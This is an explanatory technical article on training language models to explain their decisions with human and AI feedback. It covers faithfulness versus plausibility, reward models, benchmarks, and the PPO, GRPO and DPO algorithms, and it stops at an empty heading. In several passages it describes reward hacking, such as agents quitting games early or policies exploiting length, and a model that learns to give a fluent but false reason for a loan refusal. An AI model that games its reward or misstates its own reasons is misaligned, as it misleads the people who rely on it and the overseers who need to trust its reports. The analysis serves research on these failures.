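# Training language models to explain with human and AI feedback, and the limits of a single reward

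## What it means to train a model to explain

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. They then usually train it further on judgements of its own output, so that it produces more of what the judges approve of. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people supply the judgements. In a closely related method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model supplies them. Both use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

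Both methods can improve many qualities that a judge can recognise in text, such as helpfulness or tone, and researchers also use them to train models that explain. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that in settings such as fact-checking, users want to know how a model reached its answer so that they can decide whether to rely on it. Some explanations are highlights, which mark the parts of the input that mattered most. Researchers usually compute these with separate techniques, without retraining the model. Others are natural language explanations, which are free text, or chains of thought, which are steps that the model writes before its answer. Preference training acts on text that a model writes, so it can shape natural language explanations and chains of thought.

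### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loan applications, and the model refuses one because of the applicant's postcode. With a different postcode and everything else unchanged, the model would have approved the loan. The applicant wants to know why they were refused, and there are three candidate explanations.

- **A**, in plain words: the postcode on the application counted heavily against it, and that settled the outcome.
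- **B**, in technical words: the postcode feature made the largest contribution to the estimated default risk and moved it past the approval threshold.
- **C**, fluent and false: the applicant's income is too low for a loan of this size, and the repayments would have strained the monthly budget.

A and B are true of the model. C is false, but it is the sort of reason people expect from a bank, and a reader can't tell from its wording that it is false.

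### Three tasks that share a name

"Explaining" covers at least three different jobs, and a training method that does well at one of them may do badly at another.

One job of an explanation is to teach a reader about a subject. The applicant might ask how credit scoring works in general. A good answer gives her a correct understanding that she can use, say to decide which debt to pay off first. The subject lies outside the model, so people can check the answer with an expert or a textbook without knowing how the model produced it.

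A model's reasons for its own answer are harder to check. Here the loan model itself writes A, B or C, and the explanation succeeds if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. An expert on lending cannot settle this. Low income is a sound reason to refuse a loan, so C would teach credit policy well, but it does not describe how this model reached its decision.

In the remaining task, a language model explains the decision of another agent. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained models to do this for units in the strategy game StarCraft II and for systems that answer multiple-choice questions. They gave the explaining model the situation but withheld the decision, because a model that knows the decision can restate it instead of explaining it. An explanation succeeded if a third party, the language model GPT-4o in their automatic tests,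 could infer the true decision from it. This criterion is clear but weaker than it looks. Explanation C would pass, because a reader who learns that the applicant's income is too low will infer "refused" as readily as a reader of explanation A.

Explanation has more purposes once people are involved. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) draws on research into human explanation and lists five: improving one's own understanding, checking someone else's, teaching, assigning blame, and justifying or persuading. Persuasion is the awkward one, since C serves it very well.

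### Plausible, faithful, simulatable

Most of the vocabulary for what is wrong with C comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to its readers, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's decision. C is plausible but unfaithful. B is faithful, but many applicants would find it less convincing.

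Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is implausible, the judge may at least discount it. If it is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on a false belief about why the model made that prediction, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this may be the worst case. Six years later, Sun keeps this distinction and adds *utility*, or whether the explanation helps its user reach a goal.

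A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misstates what the model relied on. They therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human opinions of an explanation's quality, and people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

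They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which it misleads. Explanation A leaves out whatever small part the applicant's income and debts played, but it is still far more faithful than C, and a useful measure has to reflect that difference.

*Simulatability* is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the decisions of the system it explains. It is attractive because it replaces an opinion about the explanation with a prediction that turns out right or wrong. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), the observer reads one case with its explanation, forms a mental picture of the model, and uses it to predict the model's output on a new case. For example, if a second applicant has the same income but a postcode that the model favours, a reader of A expects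 an approval, while a reader of C expects another refusal and is wrong. The new case therefore reveals the flaw in C, which the original case could not do.

The relationship between simulatability and faithfulness is less settled. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model acting as judge. On that view, the result depends partly on who is predicting. A true explanation that cites feature contributions may not improve the predictions of a reader who does not know what a feature contribution is. For this reason, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares predictions made before and after the predictor sees the explanation.

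### Why train on preferences

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody has a formula for a good explanation. A hand-written reward could give a point for naming a factor from the application and a point for short sentences, and deduct for jargon. Under that rule, C would score full marks and B would lose some. The difficulty is old, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases in which systems exploited a hand-written reward, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

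Imitation avoids the formula because the model learns to reproduce good explanations written by people. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) observes that the imitation objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. Swapping "postcode" for "income" in explanation A, for example, changes only one word but makes the explanation false.

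Comparisons are easier for people to give. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it, and they found comparisons easier for people than numerical scores in some domains. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to score text consistently on an absolute scale, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in experiments on synthetic tasks. An applicant who could never have written explanation A can still see that it is clearer than B, but comparing the two doesn't help her tell whether the postcode decided her case.

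### The recipe and its history

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the model to imitate example responses. They then sample several responses to the same prompt, and raters mark which one is better. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response. Finally, an algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Before training, the loan model might produce responses like C half the time and responses like A a fifth of the time, and training changes those probabilities. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the starting model.

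Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew out of work on games and simulated robots. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011; the name RLHF came later. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks. Their raters compared video clips one to two seconds long, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, a version of GPT-2, in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues used it for summaries of Reddit posts in 2020. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT on general requests from users, with 40 contractors as raters. The raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT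 to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues note that the training fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

### What a baseline is for

Researchers judge whether a new method trains better explainers by comparing it with a *baseline*, which is another method or model. A poorly tuned baseline can make a mediocre method look strong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the baseline as an experimental control and recommends that researchers tune it as carefully as their own method.

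The choice of baseline can greatly change how large an improvement looks. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatic tuning of the software that runs language models, the same tuned program is 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version and 2.03 times as fast as a fair baseline. The effect was smaller for InstructGPT. Raters preferred its largest version to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few worked examples, the figure fell to 71%. Since 50% would be a tie, the better prompt removed about 40% of InstructGPT's lead.

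Simple baselines matter too. Raters preferred summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' model to those from supervised models and even to human-written ones, but not to summaries made by copying the first three sentences of the article. Without that last comparison, the result would have looked much more impressive. Stiennon and colleagues checked their comparisons more carefully than most. They confirmed that their supervised training procedure matched the best published systems of mid-2019 on a standard news dataset, and they measured how much of their model's advantage came from writing longer summaries. At the larger of their two model sizes, length accounted for about a third of the gap between feedback training and supervised training.

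Weak baselines seem to be common, although the broadest count comes from a neighbouring field. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, extracted results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on learning from graph-structured data. Of the papers analysed, 67.1% contained at least one result that was significantly worse than one another paper had already published for the same method. The true rate could be lower, because some mismatches may reflect different test conditions that the automatic extraction cannot always separate. In reinforcement learning for language models, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers and found that most under-reported how well the model did before training. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the starting model when the starting model was measured correctly.

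In preference training, it is also not obvious which algorithm makes the stronger baseline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an alternative to PPO that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. PPO outperformed DPO on identical data in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). In Yang and colleagues' explanation experiments, however, DPO beat PPO on all three tasks that included both, for example by 71.3% to 65.3% on StarCraft. Both results can be right because the tasks and data differ, but a researcher who ran only one algorithm could easily have picked the weaker one.

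The choice of algorithm may also matter less than the attention it gets suggests. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 20 variants of DPO, and none was significantly better than the original. With five runs each and a strict significance threshold, the study could have missed small gains. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly concludes that the starting model and the data matter far more than the algorithm. If so, a new method can beat a baseline by a wide margin just because the baseline started from a weaker model or learned from poorer data.

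The "RLHF" baselines in Yang and colleagues' experiments are also mislabelled, because human preferences did not determine which explanations counted as better. The baselines are PPO, DPO and a related algorithm, all trained on pairs of explanations that o1-mini, a language model, wrote. It produced the preferred explanation from the true decision and the rejected one from a randomly chosen wrong decision. Twelve people then scored a 5% sample and rated the preferred explanations higher, at 3.53 against 2.26 on a four-point scale, so the pairs are not arbitrary. Beating these baselines is evidence that the new method outperforms three algorithms trained on synthetic pairs. Readers who see the label "RLHF" will naturally take it as a win over training on human judgements, a comparison that Yang and colleagues did not make.

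## From comparisons to a reward score

Reward modelling turns judgements about pairs of responses into a score for any single response. For the refused loan, developers would give the language model the application and the decision, sample several explanations, and show them to raters. The responses being compared can come from several models or from people. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from their current policy, the starting policy and several baselines with summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts.

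Comparing one pair at a time is slow, so Ouyang and colleagues had each rater rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. If a rater puts C above B and B above A, the dataset gains the pairs C over B, B over A, and C over A.

### What raters were told, and how often they agreed

To tell raters what "better" meant, Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary, with the more important ones first: it captures the essence of the post, is clear, is accurate, serves the same purpose as the post, is concise, and matches the post's style. They gave no fixed rule for trading one quality against another, and expected raters to learn how to do so from practice and feedback. Before comparing two summaries, raters read them without the post and wrote down what they took each one to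 mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post could easily miss.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to judge answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned from labels in which a more helpful answer could rank above a more truthful one.

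Even well-trained raters often disagreed. In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, two raters judging the same pair agreed 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On a subset that the researchers also labelled, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. When the researchers discussed the cases, their agreement rose to about 95%. Many of the original disagreements may have come from details that one reader had missed, although discussion also puts pressure on people to agree. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group who produced none of it.

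These agreement rates limit a reward model's measured accuracy. If two raters from the same pool agree 72.6% of the time, a predictor that always picked the majority's choice would match a single rater's label only 73% to 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper one if they split in the same proportion on every pair. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the raters they learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of raters outside that group with 69.6%. These results are better than they would seem if the limit were 100%.

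The datasets were small by current standards. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts and roughly ten times as many pairs. In the summarisation experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes newer reward models, including one trained on 80,000 pairs and another trained on more than 2.4 million, some of them synthetic.

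### The Bradley–Terry model

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that outputs one number. The result takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, r. Raters never supply these scores, so training has to infer them from the pairs. It does this with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and links the scores of two responses to the probability that a rater prefers one of them:

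P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as r₁ − r₂ grows. During training, y₁ is the response that the rater preferred, and the loss for that pair is −log σ(r₁ − r₂). The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher than the other and large when it scores much lower.

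Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 0, B a score of 1 and C a score of 2.

| Pair | Score gap | Predicted probability | Loss if the rater makes this choice | Loss if the rater makes the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| C over B | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| C over A | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Each training step changes the scores to reduce the loss, and each choice pushes on the pair's gap in proportion to the predicted probability of the opposite choice. When a rater picks C over A, the push widens the gap with a strength of 0.12. When a rater picks A over C, it narrows the gap with a strength of 0.88. If 88 out of 100 raters pick C, the pushes balance (88 × 0.12 = 12 × 0.88) and the gap stays at 2. The false explanation then keeps the highest score, because the formula fits only the raters' choices.

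Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. If the scores were 100, 101 and 102, every probability and loss in the table would be the same. The amount added can even differ from prompt to prompt, so developers could add 5 to the score of every explanation for one applicant and subtract 3 from every score for another without changing the loss. C's score of 2 doesn't mean that C is good, since all three explanations could be poor. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* that a score has no clear meaning outside a comparison.

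Both classic projects chose a constant by convention, shifting every score in the dataset by the same amount so that human-written responses averaged zero. After this shift, we still cannot tell whether an explanation that scores 1.5 for one applicant is better than one that scores 0.5 for another.

### What the formula assumes

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one score for all raters. If 60% of choices favour A over B, the fitted difference between their scores is about 0.41. The difference is the same whether every rater picks A 60% of the time, or 60% of raters always pick A because it uses plain words and the other 40% always pick B because it uses technical ones.

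It also treats choices as independent, so that, given the scores, knowing one choice doesn't help predict the next. Rankings break this assumption. A rater who has put C above B and B above A cannot put A above C, so the third pair adds little information. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training pairs too closely and doing worse on new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each ranking together.

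Finally, the formula assumes that the noise in raters' choices depends only on the score gap, so any two of the probabilities in the table determine the third. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Over two such gaps, the odds multiply to about 7.4 to 1, which gives the 0.88 probability for C over A. If raters chose C over A only 60% of the time, perhaps because seeing the two side by side made them wonder about the postcode, no set of three scores could fit all the data.

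Noise in real comparisons also depends on the rater's skill and the difficulty of the pair. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least skilled raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. The formula can represent a hard pair only as a small gap in reward, so if raters can't tell which of two explanations is true and split evenly, the reward model learns that the two are equally good.

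### When the text is an explanation

Raters of summaries could check a summary's accuracy against the original post. A rater of loan explanations has the application and the decision but can't see how the decision was made, so what she can check depends on the question.

| Question to the rater | What she can check | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| Which explanation is clearer? | The wording, which is all she needs | A |
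| Which is more convincing? | Her own reaction | C |
| Which is correct? | Very little, unless she can rerun the model with another postcode | C, if she relies on how banks usually decide |
| Which is more useful? | Little, until the applicant acts on it | Hard to say in advance |

When raters are asked only which explanation is "better", each weighs these questions in her own way, and the reward model reduces the combined judgment to one number. Telling raters to put correctness first would not help much if they cannot check it, because they would probably fall back on whether the explanation sounds right.

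Stiennon and colleagues, working with summaries, had raters write down their understanding first, and this method might carry over better. A rater would read only the explanation, then write what change to the application would have led to an approval. Developers could then make that change and run the loan model again, which would turn the rating into a test of simulatability. This takes more work than a simple comparison, but it could expose C.

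The reward model can detect errors in a text when its input contains the relevant facts. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in human-written summaries, and their larger reward model scored the original above the altered version 97.2% of the time. This ability doesn't help it choose between "postcode" and "income", because both words appear on the application and nothing there shows which one decided the case.

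Surface features such as length also affect the score. Stiennon and colleagues had raters improve summaries with small edits, then looked at the edits that also shortened them. People preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. The reward model apparently used length as a partial proxy for quality, which a policy can later exploit.

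Jiang and colleagues look for such influences in individual comparisons. They have a language model make the higher-scoring response slightly worse in one respect, or the other response slightly better. They do this for 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, verbosity and assertiveness, and record which changes reverse the reward model's ranking. In the loan example, a rewrite of C could keep the false reason but sound less certain. If C's score then dropped below A's, that would suggest its confident tone had put it ahead. A rewrite may accidentally change more than one attribute, so a pattern across many comparisons is much better evidence than a single reversal.

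### Testing a reward model

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that training a separate reward model lets researchers evaluate it before they train a policy against it. Researchers usually test the model on new pairs of responses where the better one is known, and count how often it gives that response the higher score. *RewardBench* (2024) made this a standard benchmark, with prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected response.

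Reward models soon did very well on RewardBench, so Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users, which reward models are less likely to have been trained on. For most prompts, the reward model must give the highest score to the one correct response out of four, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. Five groups of prompts test factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth group, called Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without large gaps between the correct ones.

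Scores fell by about 20 points on average. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, went from a reported 95.0 on the original benchmark to 76.5 on the new one, though part of that drop comes from the change in format. The best reward model in Malik and colleagues' results averaged 84.1, with 98.4 for staying on topic but only 66.3 for following precise instructions.

RewardBench 2 is still in use: *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests on it and four other benchmarks, which cover human preferences, objectively correct answers, choosing the best response from a larger set, and resistance to differences in length and formatting. We could still infer little about explanation C from a high score on these benchmarks. The factual part of RewardBench 2 is the most relevant, but it tests for errors about the world, and two language models supplied its labels by agreeing on which responses were accurate.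 None of RewardBench 2's six domains tests whether an explanation is true of the system it explains.

Many recent reward models write a rationale before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models of this kind, including general-purpose models from 2025 such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most scored around 90% on pairs of responses from RewardBench 2, a format that is easier than choosing from four. None reached 70% on a set of human preferences from another benchmark. Weak judgement and disagreement among the people who supplied the labels may each explain part of that shortfall.

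### From benchmark accuracy to a better policy

A reward model is useful for training only if it produces a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues designed their successor to RewardBench partly to fix this. They report that its scores correlate strongly with results from best-of-n sampling, where the reward model scores n responses and the highest-scoring one is kept. For PPO training, they claim only that the benchmark provides a helpful signal. They also found that performance can drop significantly when the reward model and the policy are trained from different base models, so the highest-scoring reward model may be a poor choice for a particular policy.

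*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) supports a similar view with training runs that used reward models of different sizes. RewardBench scores tracked quality overall, but a higher score did not reliably lead to a better policy. The policy's responses kept getting longer with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, but their length was much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one.

Lai and colleagues provide the clearest counterexample. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions with each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy was almost identical. They scored 74.1% and 74.7% on one benchmark, 87.9% and 88.5% on pairs from RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on a third. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, but performance collapsed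 when the policy was trained with RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues' explanation is that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. In their example, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but for its bullet points and not for its sympathy. A policy trained on that judgement could learn to write bullet points. When the models' verdicts on the RewardBench 2 pairs were correct, the rationale missed the real reason 36.7% of the time for RRM-32B and 20.1% of the time for Qwen3-14B. Training reward models to get the reason right as well as the verdict improved the resulting policies.

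This is good evidence that equally accurate reward models can differ in an important way, but weaker evidence about the cause. The collapse involves one pair of reward models, which differ in much more than their rationales. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the rationales matched them, although Lai and colleagues checked its judgements against human ones. A reward model's rationale is also itself an explanation, and it may not be faithful to how the model reached its verdict.

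Part of the problem is how the benchmarks count errors. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ranking accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some do no damage in training and a few help. For example, if the loan model almost never writes explanations like B, a wrong score for B would rarely affect training, but a wrong score for the common C could ruin it. Across three model families, measures that weight errors by their likely harm usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its own benchmark tracks policy quality much more closely than other benchmarks do, a claim that should be tested independently.

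For now, a researcher who needs a strong RLHF baseline can use benchmark scores to rule out poor reward models, but not to pick the best one. Picking the best one requires training a policy against each remaining candidate and comparing the policies' outputs using a measure that doesn't come from the reward models.

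## Training the model against the reward

The last stage of RLHF trains the policy to earn a higher average score while staying close to the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the policy is kept close because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because an unrestrained policy can collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer.

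### The objective and its optimum

For one prompt, the task is to find the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The sum runs over every possible response y, and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat, so at β = 1, one nat of divergence offsets one point of reward.

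Suppose the reference model mostly writes true explanations, with probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2 as before. Leaving the model alone gives an average reward of 0.7 and no drift, so at β = 1 the objective is 0.70. Always writing C gives a reward of 2 but a drift of log(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats, so the objective falls to 0.39. The best policy is between these two.

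To find it, define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and we are left with

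β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

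Even when training works perfectly, the false explanation goes from one in five responses to more than half, and to four in five when the penalty for drift is smaller.

Halving β has the same effect as doubling every gap between scores, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward model's scores. The arbitrary constant in the scores has no effect, because adding 5 to every score for one applicant multiplies all the weights by the same factor, and dividing by Z cancels it. Under this formula, training only reweights what the reference model can already write. If the reference model gave explanation A a probability of zero, no reward could make the trained model produce A.

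Nobody can compute π\* directly for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible text. The algorithms below either approach π\* by trial and error or avoid computing Z.

### One step of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. When applied to a language model, PPO repeatedly samples responses, scores them and updates the policy. Suppose that partway through training at β = 1, the policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

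The policy writes explanations for a batch of applications, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts the KL penalty, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), from each score. C is now twice as likely as it was under the reference model, so its score falls by log 2 = 0.69. A is now less likely, so its score rises by 0.51.

The next step is to calculate the *advantage*, which is how much better a response did than expected. PPO trains another network, the value model, to predict the penalised reward, and the advantage is the actual penalised reward minus that prediction. If the value model is accurate, it predicts the current average of 0.98.

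| Explanation | Score | Penalty | Score after penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.51 | 0.51 | −0.47 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.02 |
| C | 2 | 0.69 | 1.31 | +0.33 |

The update therefore makes C more likely and A less likely. At the optimum, all three penalised scores would equal 1.03 and every advantage would be zero, so the update would leave the policy unchanged.

PPO also limits how much it learns from one batch. Let ρ be the new probability of a response divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The update maximises the average of

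min( ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

where clip keeps ρ within the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. C stops earning credit once its probability reaches 0.48, and lowering A below 0.24 brings no further gain. If an update moves a probability in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the full loss. Clipping makes it safe to pass over the same batch several times before sampling again. In Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2. Without clipping or any penalty, the average was −0.39.

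Clipping discourages large changes from the policy's own recent version, but many small steps can still take the policy far from the reference model. Of the two, only the KL penalty directly discourages that drift.

A response is a sequence of tokens, and PPO applies the ratio and the advantage to each one. The reward model usually scores only the finished text, so the value model has to predict that score after every token. If its predictions are poor, PPO gives credit to the wrong tokens.

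### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it for training on mathematics. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm uses the group's average reward as the expected reward. Most versions also divide by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

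If the policy writes A twice, B once and C once, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 2, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Each copy of A gets an advantage of −0.90, B gets 0.30 and C gets 1.51. The policy is then trained on these advantages with a clipped update like PPO's. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a variant called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

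GRPO is now the usual choice for reinforcement learning on language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the dominant method and names three open-source training libraries, TRL, OpenRLHF and veRL, that use it by default. *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes its popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO. New methods still use it as the baseline. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a gain of 6.0 points over GRPO across five mathematics benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.6.

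Dropping the value model seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *AgentArk* (2026) trained models with PPO and with GRPO, which has no value model, on the same reward signals. PPO scored higher in six of eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.7 points. GRPO needed much less computation, though its updates were somewhat noisier.

Two habits from training on mathematics need care when the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. The first is omitting the KL penalty to encourage exploration, as many GRPO projects do, including *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025). This sets β to zero, so the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. In mathematics that response is correct, but for the refused loan it is response C. The second is averaging the loss over a response's tokens, which *GRPO-λ* (2025) says favours shorter responses. Averaging reinforces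 each token of a good response more when the response is short, but it also penalises each token of a bad response less when the response is long.

### DPO

Direct preference optimisation uses the optimum itself to avoid both the reward model and the sampling. The rearranged formula above expresses a reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. When we subtract one from the other, β log Z cancels, and with it the sum that nobody could compute. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and replaced π\* with the policy in training. With y₁ as the preferred response and y₂ as the rejected one, the loss is

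−log σ( β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) )

The policy now also serves as the reward model, with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as an implicit reward. For the optimal policy at β = 1 in the table, this reward is 0.97 for C and −1.03 for A. The difference of 2 equals the gap between their scores, so the loss when a rater picks C over A is again 0.13.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each step then raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

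The DPO loss constrains only the responses in the pairs, and only relative to each other. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, adapted here to the loan. The only pair in the data prefers A to C. The reference model writes A and C half the time each, and never writes D, which is irrelevant. A policy that writes A 10% of the time, C never and D 90% of the time reaches the minimum loss, because it ranks A infinitely far above C. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective could never produce D. This is an extreme case, since real models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero. But in a larger synthetic test, DPO raised the probability of one response absent from the pairs from 0.11 to 0.23.

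DPO also tends to exploit length. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found this most strongly in smaller models. They also found that quality started to fall as the policy drifted, often before the first pass through the data was complete. IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of continually widening it, drifted less.

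### Single labels: KTO

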